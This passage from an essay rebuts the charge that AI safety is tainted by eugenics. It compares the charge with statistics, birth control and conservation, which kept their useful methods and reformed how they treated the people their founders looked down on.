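One way to test the fifth link is to apply the same reasoning to fields the critics do not want to discredit. Statistics has a much closer connection to eugenics than AI safety does. Galton developed correlation and regression in the 1880s while studying heredity. Karl Pearson, who gave the correlation coefficient its usual modern form, and Ronald Fisher, who invented the analysis of variance, both held the Galton chair of eugenics at University College London (UCL). Researchers now use their methods to measure racial bias in software, and nobody thinks the results are wrong because of where the methods came from.

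The founders' beliefs did influence how they used the methods. In 1925 Pearson and Margaret Moul used their study of Jewish immigrant children in London to argue for restricting immigration. The comparison with AI safety is also imperfect. Nobody can prove what a superintelligence would do the way a mathematician can prove a theorem about correlation, so forecasting leaves more room for prejudice. In 2020 UCL took Galton's and Pearson's names off two lecture theatres and a building, and the next year it apologised for its part in eugenics. American statistical societies dropped Fisher's name from a leading award but, like UCL, kept using the mathematics.

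Margaret Sanger, who opened the first birth control clinic in the United States in 1916, sought eugenicists' support and favoured sterilising people she considered unfit. Contraceptives work just as well whatever she believed, and most women use them for their own reasons. But in family planning, eugenic practices outlived the eugenics movement. In 1973 a federally funded family planning agency in Alabama had two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, sterilised, aged fourteen and twelve. Their mother, who could not read, had marked the consent form with an X. After lawsuits and protests, the federal government required informed consent, a thirty-day wait and a minimum age of 21 for sterilisations it paid for. In 2020 Planned Parenthood of Greater New York took Sanger's name off its Manhattan clinic, but the consent rules had done far more to protect women.

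Madison Grant, whose racist book *The Passing of the Great Race* impressed Hitler, helped found the Bronx Zoo and the Save the Redwoods League. The redwoods are worth saving for reasons that have nothing to do with him. But conservationists of his time tended to think of wild land as empty, even where settlers had recently driven out the people who lived there. In 2022 the league gave 523 acres of redwood forest in California to a council of Native tribes.

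People in all three fields kept what worked, and the most useful reforms changed how they treated those the founders had looked down on. An AI company could similarly add racial discrimination to the harms that would make it delay a release. It would still have just as much reason to check whether its models were breaking into other people's computers.
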